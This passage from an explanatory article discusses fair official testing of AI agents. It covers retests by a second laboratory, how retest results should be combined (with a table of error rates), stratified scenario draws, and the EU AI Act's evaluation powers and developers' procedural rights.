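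If the developer suspects that the laboratory made a mistake, a second laboratory can rerun the same scenarios on the frozen agent. Anti-doping agencies similarly divide each urine sample into two bottles. An athlete who tests positive can ask for an analysis of the second bottle and attend its opening. If the second analysis doesn't confirm the first, the agency can't treat the first as a positive test.

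A developer whose agent failed only through bad luck needs a new draw of scenarios, but it matters how the tester combines the results. Suppose an agent must pass 15 of 20 scenarios, and the tester wants to approve agents with a true pass rate of 80% and reject those with a rate of 60%.

| Rule after a failed test | 80% agent wrongly fails | 60% agent wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 20% | 13% |
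| A new draw of 20 replaces the first | 4% | 24% |
| A new draw is added, and the agent must pass 30 of 40 | 10% | 14% |

If a retest result replaces the first result, the chance of approving a bad agent almost doubles. Adding the two results together halves the number of good agents that fail and lets through hardly any more bad ones. Euro NCAP limits the risk of approving a bad car after a repeat run by requiring the car to pass both runs.

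### Different draws for different developers

A tester can easily give every developer the same scenarios if it tests all agents in the same week, but a developer who comes three months later could have heard about the scenarios drawn earlier.

When each developer's test is drawn separately, some developers get an easier one. Suppose 400 of the 500 scenarios are easy and 100 are hard, and two identical agents each pass 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Each agent would average 80% across all 500. If one agent's draw of 20 scenarios contains two hard ones and the other's contains seven, their expected scores are 85% and 72.5%.

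A stratified draw prevents this by using the public random number to select 16 easy scenarios and four hard ones for every developer. The tester has to assign every scenario to a group and publish the number in each group before it sees the agents. Otherwise, it could move scenarios between groups to help a developer. It can include each scenario's group in that scenario's digest.

Stratifying reduces the effect of luck only modestly, because which scenarios an agent passes within each group still depends on chance. The standard error falls from 8.9 points to 7.7, and two identical agents would still differ by 10 points or more about half the time. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 133 stratified scenarios. Twenty scenarios are enough for a rough check but not for ranking agents.

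### Official tests under the EU's AI Act

Few AI laws provide for official tests of models. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't set up state tests.

The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a shopping agent. The Office may do this if the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other means, including the source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

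Before the Commission restricts a model or orders its withdrawal, the developer is normally entitled to at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is urgent. The decision must state its exact grounds and the available remedies. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its response. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

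The Act doesn't specify whether a developer may see the questions in an official evaluation or demand a second test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality, so a developer might get a summary of a hidden scenario instead of its text. The Act leaves the details of evaluations to the Commission's implementing rules, which could provide for a sealed panel and a retest by another laboratory.
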